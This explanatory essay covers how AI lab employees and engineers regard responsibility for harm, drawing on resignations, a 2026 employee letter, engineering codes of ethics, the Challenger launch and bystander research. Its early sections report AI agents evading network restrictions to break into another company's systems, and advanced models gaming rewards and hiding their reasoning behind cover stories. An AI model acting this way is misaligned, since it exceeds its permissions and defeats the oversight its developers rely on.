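Pretraining researchers at frontier labs work on the first stage of building a large model, in which it learns general patterns from huge amounts of text. Developers can turn the result into almost any product, so these researchers are about as far from its final use as an engineer can be. Most of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed thought preventing harm was someone else's job. Yet on 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger put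 the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

Lab staff are closer to some catastrophic risks than their place in the supply chain suggests. Unlike a face-recognition model, which harms nobody until a customer deploys it, a model that its developers cannot control may do damage before it has any customers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the individual steps. Staff are further removed from misuse, and a pretraining researcher has no more contact with a terrorist who asks a chatbot about pathogens than with a border agency that uses face recognition.

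An engineer can be terrified of what AI may do without feeling responsible for preventing it, and think instead that governments or executives must do so. Much of what lab staff have published expresses fear more clearly than responsibility.

### Why lab staff worry

Labs may attract people who were already worried. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former frontier-lab staff, in August and September 2025. Participants from the labs said "deep believers" often left universities to join the labs. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests how much such people can differ from their colleagues. It asked, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety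 researchers averaged 4.71, while academics and engineers both averaged below 4.

Recruitment of people already worried about catastrophic risk explains the concern on safety teams better than the concern among other staff. The people who signed a public letter in July 2026 about the pace of AI included a recruiter, a network engineer and an account executive who sells to the public sector. Their employers probably did not hire them for their views on extinction, though some of these staff may have chosen their employer for its views.

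Company culture also matters. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that leaders talked openly about the dangers of self-improving AI and encouraged staff to think about them. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Lab staff may therefore be freer than academics to voice their fears, as well as more fearful. But the sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to talk, and ten of those came through referrals and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers.

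A company's mission can lead its staff to take a danger seriously and still regard their own work as the answer to it. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Anthropic's staff believed that no rival would act as responsibly. Gusterson found a similar belief among nuclear weapons scientists at Livermore, who thought they were designing the weapons so that nobody would ever use them.

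Field and colleagues counted only five frontier companies, which should make responsibility harder for their employees to avoid. Employees cannot say, as the author of a tracking library can, that users would have found one of many substitutes. Swante Scholz, a Google employee, worried in a comment on the July letter that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". But having so few companies makes the company's contribution easier to see than the individual's, since each lab has thousands of staff. It also gives employees an excuse, because everyone knows which rival would gain if their company stopped.

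Staff at the labs also see new capabilities before the public does. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that insiders differed in having "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code with suggestions from Claude, but that he now wrote none and Claude ran his experiments. Staff do not always understand what they see, however. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorized network traffic in May but did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate what their models can do.

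In 2024 the company Gladstone AI completed a report for the US State Department after speaking to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to Perrigo's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (2024), the report quoted lab staff without naming them or their employers. One complained of a "lax approach to safety". Another thought their lab could not contain a human-level AI that tried to escape, although the lab expected to build one soon. Others doubted that the labs could stop a skilled attacker from stealing their models. Many hesitated to go public because they expected to lose their influence over later decisions.

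Some staff were already worried by 2024, so the incidents of 2026 cannot have created the worry, though they probably spread it. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google testing what AI models can do, wrote in July that the recent pace had still been "a shock". The early worry more likely came from recruitment and company culture, while direct experience is the likelier reason that more staff came to share it. No survey has followed the same employees over those two years, so the evidence for this is indirect.

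### The July 2026 letter

Employees of several labs published the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees warn that automating AI research could speed up development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", so society may need "the option to buy time". They argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for a joint slowdown do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

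The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day, along with their 70 comments. The list had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

Senior signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, also signed. Amodei's signature means something different from a junior engineer's, because he can slow down at least one of the companies the letter describes.

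Most staff did not sign the letter. Mowshowitz reproduced an estimate, based on LinkedIn employee counts, that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is too high because it divides signatories from all of Google, including its cloud business, by DeepMind's headcount alone. These shares are a minimum for support for the request, since some people who agreed with it will not have seen the letter or will have preferred not to sign publicly, and they do not show how many of the rest disagreed.

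Signing took little courage at the two companies with the most signatories, because both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing against an employer's wishes would be better evidence of conviction. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some evidently saw a risk in being identified.

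Signing the letter shows support for preparing to slow down, but the wording makes it hard to tell how dangerous a signatory thinks AI is. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favours halting the development of superintelligence, called the letter progress but complained that it was "softpedaling". He thought outsiders would take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack companies, while signatories would take it to mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it let people sign however likely they thought disaster was.

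The letter's signatories acknowledge a danger and ask someone else to deal with it, as other engineers did when they spoke to Widder and Nafus. Few of the 70 comments discuss what the signatory personally ought to do. Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, was an exception, writing that "Every individual has a responsibility" for how these technologies develop. But asking for government help is not necessarily an evasion, because an engineer cannot negotiate with China, and a company could break competition law by agreeing a slowdown with its rivals.

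### Staying in order to make the work safer

Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models, agreed with much of what Coxon wrote and kept their jobs. As Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026), Hubinger said the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would overtake them.

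The case for staying is easiest to make for people who work on safety. Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind wrote that overseeing AI was "a tractable problem" that needed more research and time, and anyone who believes that has a reason to continue the research. The case is harder to make for Nicholas Joseph, who wrote in support of the letter that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". He leads pretraining at Anthropic, so his team makes the models more capable. His work reduces the danger only if it is safer to have Anthropic at the frontier than a rival.

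While his employer was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, Hubinger wrote in a post that it had no solution. That would be poor advertising, though some critics suspect that talk of extinction is a way to promote how powerful the product is. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he considered today's models low risk but worried about later ones that could repeatedly improve themselves.

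### Leaving

Coxon signed the July letter, a collective appeal, six weeks before he resigned. He told Axios for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Because he gave up those shares, he is unlikely to have spoken out to raise Anthropic's value. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic.

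Coxon feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners on safety, though he had not seen Anthropic do so. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing on. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, told Fortune that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed no private information about wrongdoing. That is true, but Coxon was objecting to the race itself, which was already public.

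Safety researchers had left frontier labs before Coxon did. When Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he was leaving OpenAI, he called the AI race a "very risky gamble", according to Nolan's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025). Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, described constant pressure on the safety team "to set aside what matters most" and mentioned bioterrorism among the dangers. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) notes that Anthropic's founders had explicitly set out to create safe AI. Unlike Adler and Sharma, Coxon had helped to make models more capable, so by leaving he also stopped doing work he thought dangerous.

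Coxon asked other researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or demand different conditions. His post drew more than 115 million views and prompted Hubinger and Marks to say publicly what they might otherwise have said only at work. Days later, Amodei wrote in an essay that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and he promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. These events would fit Glover's idea of a spiral, in which one refusal encourages another. But the break-ins and the July letter had already put both companies under pressure, and Amodei might have written the essay without Coxon's post.

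### Stopping, or managing the danger

Some lab employees want to stop training stronger models. In a comment on the July letter, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, said that building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them was "an insane and suicidal thing to do". After he resigned, Coxon suggested that preventing a global race could require a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

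In the 70 comments, no signatory asks their own employer to stop alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues' explanation is that a company that paused could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Whether they are right depends on what rivals would do, but companies can pause, as OpenAI did with some of its training after the break-in. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Pachocki, who had signed the letter, wrote in early September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He also expected powerful AI to help make later models safer, which gives a lab a reason to continue even if its staff are afraid.

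Other signatories thought the danger was real but manageable. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed despite being against stopping. Company executives have argued that more capable models are usually better at doing what users intend, though their failures can be more serious. The view that the danger is manageable is probably more common inside the labs than the comments suggest, because people who see little danger have little reason to sign a letter about it.

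### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed it was safe to release their companies' most powerful internal models. The report relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared these executives would put profits ahead of safety.

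The sources described two technical problems. The first is that more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, which labs use to improve models by having them try many approaches and rewarding success. The second is that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a "cover story". An unnamed researcher expected models smarter than people to be able "to trick us successfully".

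One option under debate was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 expected labs to do this increasingly, mainly to preserve their lead over competitors and to save scarce computing power for their own research. If safety has since become another reason, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a lab kept a model private for safety or out of self-interest. Keeping a model private would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since an unreleased model took part in it.

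An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even at a cost. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work. In these replies, neither spokesperson denied that employees are worried.

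Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate exists, but not how many people share the fears. Mills describes the sources as people inside and outside the companies, so fewer than two dozen may be employees. Roughly 16,000 people listed Anthropic or OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn in July. Journalists also hear most from people with complaints, and several sources may have described the same meeting. Readers can't check whether an unnamed source works on the models or heard about them from a colleague.

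Hubinger had already said under his own name that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, which supports part of the report. But Marks had written in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which is harder to reconcile with the employees' complaints about executives. Marks may have meant senior researchers rather than executives, or the complaints may have come mostly from OpenAI. An executive can also worry sincerely and still approve a release that an employee considers reckless.

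### Catastrophe and present military use

Someone preoccupied with human extinction could lose interest in what armies are doing with AI today. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over its sale of AI to the military and found it most painful to watch "AI ethics leaders do nothing". He had drafted a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight, according to an account in Transformer. People may also stay silent about a contract because they approve of it or fear for their jobs.

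The signature counts offer little evidence that ordinary staff support the idea. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees eventually signed the February 2026 letter on military AI, up from just over 200 in an early count reported in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The July letter had 521 signatories from the same two companies on its first day, and would have had about 710 five days later even if every new signatory had worked at one of them. The February letter therefore drew more support at the two companies, although it asked for limits on the signatories' own employers' business and the July letter had OpenAI's endorsement. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon had prompted the February letter.

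The July letter was about automated AI research, so it is not surprising that none of the 70 comments on it mentions a military or surveillance contract. People can also worry about both such contracts and catastrophic risk. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 letter from lab employees, listed inequality and misinformation alongside human extinction.

Crowding out is more plausible among senior safety staff, who need executives' goodwill to get anything done. The employees who spoke to Gladstone in 2024 already saw speaking publicly as a risk to their influence. A researcher who expects to need that influence in a dispute over a dangerous model may decide not to risk it by opposing a Pentagon contract. Fear of catastrophe can also make military work seem more acceptable. In a comment on the July letter, Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supported tools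 for pacing AI but wanted the United States to keep its lead. Someone who believes safety depends on that lead may see supplying the American military as part of the same effort.

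## What professional codes ask of engineers and whether they change conduct

Engineers who are unsure whether they are responsible for how others use their work could consult the codes of ethics that their professional societies have published for decades. The most relevant codes come from three American societies. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the largest computing society. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has members in hardware, robotics and software. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers, such as those who design bridges and power stations.

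All three codes put the public first. Members of IEEE and NSPE agree to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and ACM (2018) calls the public good "the paramount consideration". An engineer can't tell from these phrases whose safety counts when an army buys software to protect one public from another, but the codes' detailed clauses are more helpful.

### Misuse, reporting and penalties

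| | ACM (adopted 2018) | IEEE (revised 2020) | NSPE (revised 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse by others | If misuse is predictable, the best option may be not to implement the system | No specific clause, only general duties to protect the public and people's privacy | No specific clause, only a general duty to protect the public |
| Reporting danger | Report signs of risk; if leaders do nothing, whistleblowing may be necessary | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment | If overruled where life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority |
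| Penalty for a member | From a letter of admonishment to expulsion | Censure, suspension or expulsion | None in the code itself, but a state board can take away a licence under its own rules |

Parts of ACM's code clearly cover what customers do with a system. Members should avoid creating systems that "disenfranchise or oppress people", and leaders whose systems become part of society's infrastructure should keep monitoring how society uses them. ACM counts anyone with influence in an organization as a leader, so a senior engineer on a vision library with hundreds of millions of downloads could well have this duty. The code's clause on misuse is less clear about customers. It belongs to a principle about computer security, which usually concerns attackers who break in, but it doesn't mention attackers and so could also cover paying customers.

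The ACM code of ethics does not forbid work on weapons, but if a system is meant to do harm, the people responsible must ensure that the harm is ethically justified. A Ukrainian engineer who believes in defending the country could therefore build a targeting system without violating the code.

NSPE's code has the firmest wording on reporting, since members "shall" notify someone, but the duty applies in the narrowest circumstances. IEEE's code covers far more situations but does not specify whom to tell. ACM's code mostly uses "should" and includes a warning that misguided reports can do harm.

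Members have little reason to fear punishment from either computing society. ACM received five to ten complaints a year under its code, of which two to five were relevant and had enough evidence to investigate, according to a 2023 article in its magazine, *Communications of the ACM*. Don Gotterbarn, who led the code's 2018 revision, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that ACM had disciplined or expelled few people under the previous code and now preferred dialogue. In 2022, ACM's enforcement procedures let its officers decline a complaint if another organization had a more substantial interest in the dispute. An employer usually would have such an interest in a dispute about its customers. IEEE's bylaws (2022) require the votes of two-thirds of the directors present to impose a sanction.

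Someone who loses ACM membership can still work as a software engineer, and many software engineers never joined. Wolf (2024) mentions in *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* that ACM was exploring whether to apply its code to non-members.

### A vision model resold to a security service

Suppose an engineer trains a vision model to count shoppers, and the company licenses it to a reseller. A technical support request then reveals that the reseller has sold it to a foreign security service, which wants to track people at demonstrations.

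Under ACM's code, the engineer should report the risk to managers and may need to go further if they do nothing. The customer's name is probably confidential. The code allows engineers to disclose confidential information only to appropriate authorities, and only if it is evidence of a breach of the law, the organization's rules or the code. The employer has not agreed to this exception to confidentiality and could still sue for breach of contract. If the model learned from footage of real shoppers, the resale might also conflict with ACM's rule against using personal information for a new purpose without consent.

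If an IEEE member's AI were sold to a security service to track demonstrators, the IEEE code would require the member to disclose the sale promptly if it might endanger the public. The security service would reply that it protects the public, and the code provides no way to settle the disagreement. The code's commitment to protecting other people's privacy is more useful to the engineer, because tracking demonstrators invades their privacy even if no one gets hurt.

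NSPE's reporting rule fits the case badly. Surveillance threatens people's liberty first, and threatens their lives only if the service then harms those it identifies. The rule also applies only after someone has overruled the engineer's judgement, so an engineer who was not consulted about the sale would have to object first. However, NSPE forbids engineers to use their association with a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts, which makes it harder to claim that the company alone is responsible.

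ACM's code, the only one of the three written mainly for computing, gives this engineer the most guidance. But under any of them, the engineer must still judge whether this security service is likely to abuse the model, and colleagues may disagree about that. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that some questions, including whether to develop a tool at all, belong to business ethics and not to individual developers. Managers do have the power to cancel this sale, but those who have not read the support request don't know of a reason to, so the engineer at least has to tell them.

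### Why a licence gives a code more force

American states reserve some engineering work for licensed engineers. An engineer who signs and seals the plans for a bridge, for example, becomes personally answerable for them. State boards set their own rules of conduct and can suspend or revoke a licence. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two of the engineers responsible for the design.

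Most software engineers have no licence to lose. The law does not require a licensed engineer's seal on a vision model, and many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. The profession has also shown little interest in licensing. ACM opposed it in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. The national council that sets licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it.

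Licensing deters misconduct through the threat of penalties, and it also weakens the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. A civil engineer who refuses to seal unsafe plans can hold up the whole project, because the client needs a seal and any other licensed engineer who provides one risks the same penalties. A software company, by contrast, can give an objecting engineer's work to a colleague the same afternoon.

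Licensing would probably be less help to the engineer whose model went to the security service. Boards mainly punish incompetence, negligence and fraud, and a licensed engineer can design a missile factory without breaking any rule. NSPE tells its members to approve only documents that meet "applicable standards". Engineers have no such standards for which governments may buy a vision model, although they do have them for how much weight a walkway must hold.

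### Testing the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether seeing the code changed what people said they would do. They recruited 63 software engineering students, who received extra credit, and used a paid survey company to recruit 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

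Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. In each of 11 scenarios, everyone then chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Many scenarios were based on dilemmas that programmers had posted online, on topics such as collecting users' data, code quality and honesty to customers. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly whenever it detected an official test.

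The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. Because some participants might have ignored the text, the researchers repeated the analysis for students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page, and again found no significant difference.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the scenario about the responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two actions, compared with 59% of those who did not see it. The 95% confidence interval for that 12-point difference runs from about −6 to 31 points. A difference in one scenario picked out of 11 is no evidence that the code worked, but the interval shows how large an effect the study could have missed.

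The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what ACM's code adds to a general appeal to ethics. It recorded participants' intentions rather than their conduct, and its topics did not include military or police customers. Because participants read the code only once, the experiment also could not show what happens when a whole team knows a code and expects its members to follow it.

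In a side result, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have built the cheating software, while some of the others would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories of real consequences might influence developers more than principles do. But the researchers did not assign anyone to hear the story, and students who follow the news may already have been more careful. Volkswagen's own engineers had raised objections with managers but had not gone to the authorities.

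In other fields, several earlier studies cited by McNamara and colleagues found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect. One of these studies, by Harrington in 1996, found that codes did little to prevent employees from misusing computers, and that whether employees denied responsibility made a larger difference. If the same holds for software engineers, a code will have little effect on those who already believe that other people are responsible for how their work is used.

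### Later studies

A larger experiment in Sydney gave a similar result. In *The influence of ethical principles and policy awareness priming*, Richards, Nazeer Khan and colleagues asked 260 university students to judge five pairs of scenarios, each with one breach of the university's computing rules and one case that broke no rule. Some students first read material about the rules, others read about the ethical principles behind them, and a control group read neither. Students could generally tell breaches from acceptable conduct, and the reading did not make them better at it, though their comments showed that the reading had influenced how they reasoned.

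Richards and colleagues criticize McNamara's experiment because its training was negligible and every group received an ethical message. Their own study included a group that received no such message and still found no improvement, so the missing comparison probably does not explain McNamara's result. But they tested rules for using a university's computers, which have little to do with deciding whether to supply a police force.

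Developers now also write rules of conduct for AI coding agents. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, searched 40,079 agent instruction files from 8,893 software projects and closely analysed 702 samples. The ethical rules they found were concrete but mostly concerned developers, maintainers and other project members, whereas public ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society. Nobody had tested whether the agents followed the rules. An agent working from these files will seldom have a written reason to question what the software is for. This doesn't prove that developers are indifferent to the public, since an instruction file is a natural place for rules about how to write code. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) calls for research on whether developers who work with agents become less likely to notice ethical issues themselves.

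### How engineering education affects concern for the public

Engineers usually encounter a professional code after years of learning what their teachers regard as real engineering. For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed about 300 students who began engineering degrees at four American colleges in 2003. She surveyed them during their studies and 18 months after graduation, asking how important they considered professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social consciousness.

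The engineering students Cech studied became less concerned about public welfare over the course of their education. Cech attributes this to a "culture of disengagement" in which engineers learn to treat political questions as outside their work, to value technical skills above social ones, and to believe that society already rewards people fairly. An engineer trained this way might read the ACM's clause on oppressive systems and agree with it, but not connect it with a project to improve a face detector's accuracy.

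The decline alone doesn't prove that engineering courses caused it, because students of other subjects may also lose some idealism as they approach the job market. The differences Cech found between programmes are better evidence, since students' commitment to public welfare was related to how much their programme emphasized ethics and social issues. Idealistic students may have chosen those programmes, but the result gives universities a reason to include ethics and social issues in technical courses.

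*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that engineers receive no systematic education in ethics and that their organizations do not empower them to raise concerns. Universities can provide the education, but they cannot give engineers the power to raise concerns at work.

### The case for codes

The philosopher Michael Davis, who later worked on ACM's 2018 code revision, defended codes in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) as agreements among members of a profession. An engineer under pressure to cut corners can refuse more safely if other engineers are likely to refuse too. A code makes that more likely because each engineer knows what to expect of the rest. An experiment on isolated individuals cannot test this argument, because the benefit depends on colleagues who know and accept the same rules. AI engineering lacks this shared commitment, and an engineer can't count on colleagues who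 have never read the code.

Engineers can also use a code to explain an objection. The engineer who watched videos of garment workers, and whose team quietly delayed the project, could have cited ACM's rules on privacy and consent instead of relying on her own unease. Managers may find it easier to discuss a published principle than an employee's conscience. ACM's procedure for such discussions is to consider who is affected, analyse which principles apply, review the possible actions and evaluate the decision.

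IEEE's bylaws allow it to support engineers whose livelihoods are at risk because they followed its code, and to submit arguments in court on the ethical principles involved. It did so in the 1970s for three engineers whom BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system, had fired after they warned that its automatic train control was unsafe. IEEE argued that an engineer's duty to protect the public should count as part of the employment contract, but the engineers settled before the court ruled on it. IEEE decides when to offer such help, which is no substitute for legal protection against retaliation.

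Outsiders such as journalists and customers can also judge a company's conduct against a professional code, which the company did not write and cannot quietly change, as it can its own AI principles. According to Wolf, the International Federation for Information Processing, an umbrella body for computing societies, has adopted ACM's code as its own, so the standard now reaches well beyond ACM's members.

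In the best-known protest by AI engineers, thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven. The letter appealed to Google's reputation and its motto, "Don't Be Evil", rather than to a professional code. That was probably shrewd, because executives who had built the company's image on the motto could hardly dismiss it, whereas they had never promised to follow ACM's code. Gotterbarn told Xconomy that the protest was a good sign for the profession. ACM's ethics committee has been trying to reach more working engineers, but in June 2024 only four of its 21 members came from industry.

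## Ways of organizing work that spread or concentrate responsibility

Professional codes set out what engineers owe the public, but employers decide how much engineers can find out and change. An organization that makes dual-use AI divides among its staff the knowledge of how customers use the system, the authority to change or stop that use, and the blame if harm follows. Suppose a company sells face-matching software to a police force. A support engineer can tell from error reports that officers are stopping people on weak matches. A product manager could raise the score required for a match, but never reads the error reports. If newspapers report a wrongful arrest, the company's lawyers will blame the officer who made it.

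Everyone at the company now has a reason to do nothing. The engineer can't change the score, the manager doesn't know there is a problem, and neither expects to answer for the arrest. Someone who read the reports, set the score and would have to explain any wrongful arrest would find it hard to see the problem as somebody else's. The engineers in the Manchester interviews could describe safeguards but felt they had no authority to introduce them, while executives who approve a contract from a two-page summary have authority but don't know much about what they are approving.

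### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would not seal properly in the cold. They wanted to wait until the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the coldest they had been at any earlier launch. NASA managers objected on a conference call, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, a senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

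The engineers knew most about the rings and objected, but the managers had the authority. NASA's most senior launch officials had even more authority, and nobody told them about the objection. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the call. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, saying he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. The prospect of blame made McDonald careful, but Thiokol got the signature from a manager in Utah instead.

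In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had not knowingly gambled with lives. Earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings, and both engineers and managers had repeatedly judged the damage acceptable, a pattern Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. NASA usually made contractors prove that a launch would be safe, but on the evening before the launch the engineers had to prove, with incomplete data, that it would be unsafe.

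OpenAI may have ignored warnings in a similar way. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives pressed for faster testing. The report does not show that acting on those warnings would have prevented the break-in.

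### Diffusion of responsibility

Only a few people at Thiokol understood the danger, and they spoke up. In other cases, dozens of people notice the same problem and any of them could report it. The classic experiments on this situation followed the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which newspapers said 38 neighbours had watched without calling the police. Barleben and O'Mahony point out in *Bystander Effect* that later research has cast doubt on that story, but the experiments do not depend on it.

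In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students in separate rooms discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to choke, begged for help and fell silent. Depending on the group, students believed that nobody else, one other person or four others could hear him, and they had no way to find out what the others were doing.

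| Other listeners | Participants | Reported the seizure before his microphone cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In Darley and Latané's experiment, everyone who believed they alone could hear a person having a seizure eventually reported it, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were also listening. Darley and Latané attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible when others could also act. They thought potential blame spread out in the same way, and that people who could not see the others might assume somebody had already gone for help.

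The students who did nothing were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Participants also said that the presence of other listeners had not affected their behavior, but the results show that it had. An engineer who sincerely tells an interviewer that team size doesn't affect their conscience may likewise be wrong.

The victim needs only one person to act. Darley and Latané gave the chance that at least one of *n* independent witnesses helps as 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, where *P* is the chance that each does. Applied to the percentages in the table, the formula gives 85% for one witness, 86% for two and 84% for five. By the end of the seizure, the larger number of witnesses had offset each one's lower chance of helping, but had not made help more likely. Help also came later when there were more witnesses. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses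 had acted, but none of those who thought four others were listening had. Delay matters in engineering too if it means that a warning comes after the release.

Later research supports the finding but suggests a smaller effect. In a 1981 review by Latané and Nida, which Barleben and O'Mahony describe, about 75% of people helped when alone and fewer than 53% helped when in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found a modest average difference of 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous and when the bystanders were not strangers. Engineers usually know their colleagues, which should make them more likely to act, but a misused camera network seldom looks like an emergency.

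Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?* (2019), watched security footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. But most bystanders still left it to others, since on average 16 were present and fewer than four intervened. Unlike those bystanders, who could see whether anyone was helping, an engineer usually can't tell whether a colleague has emailed the legal department about a concern.

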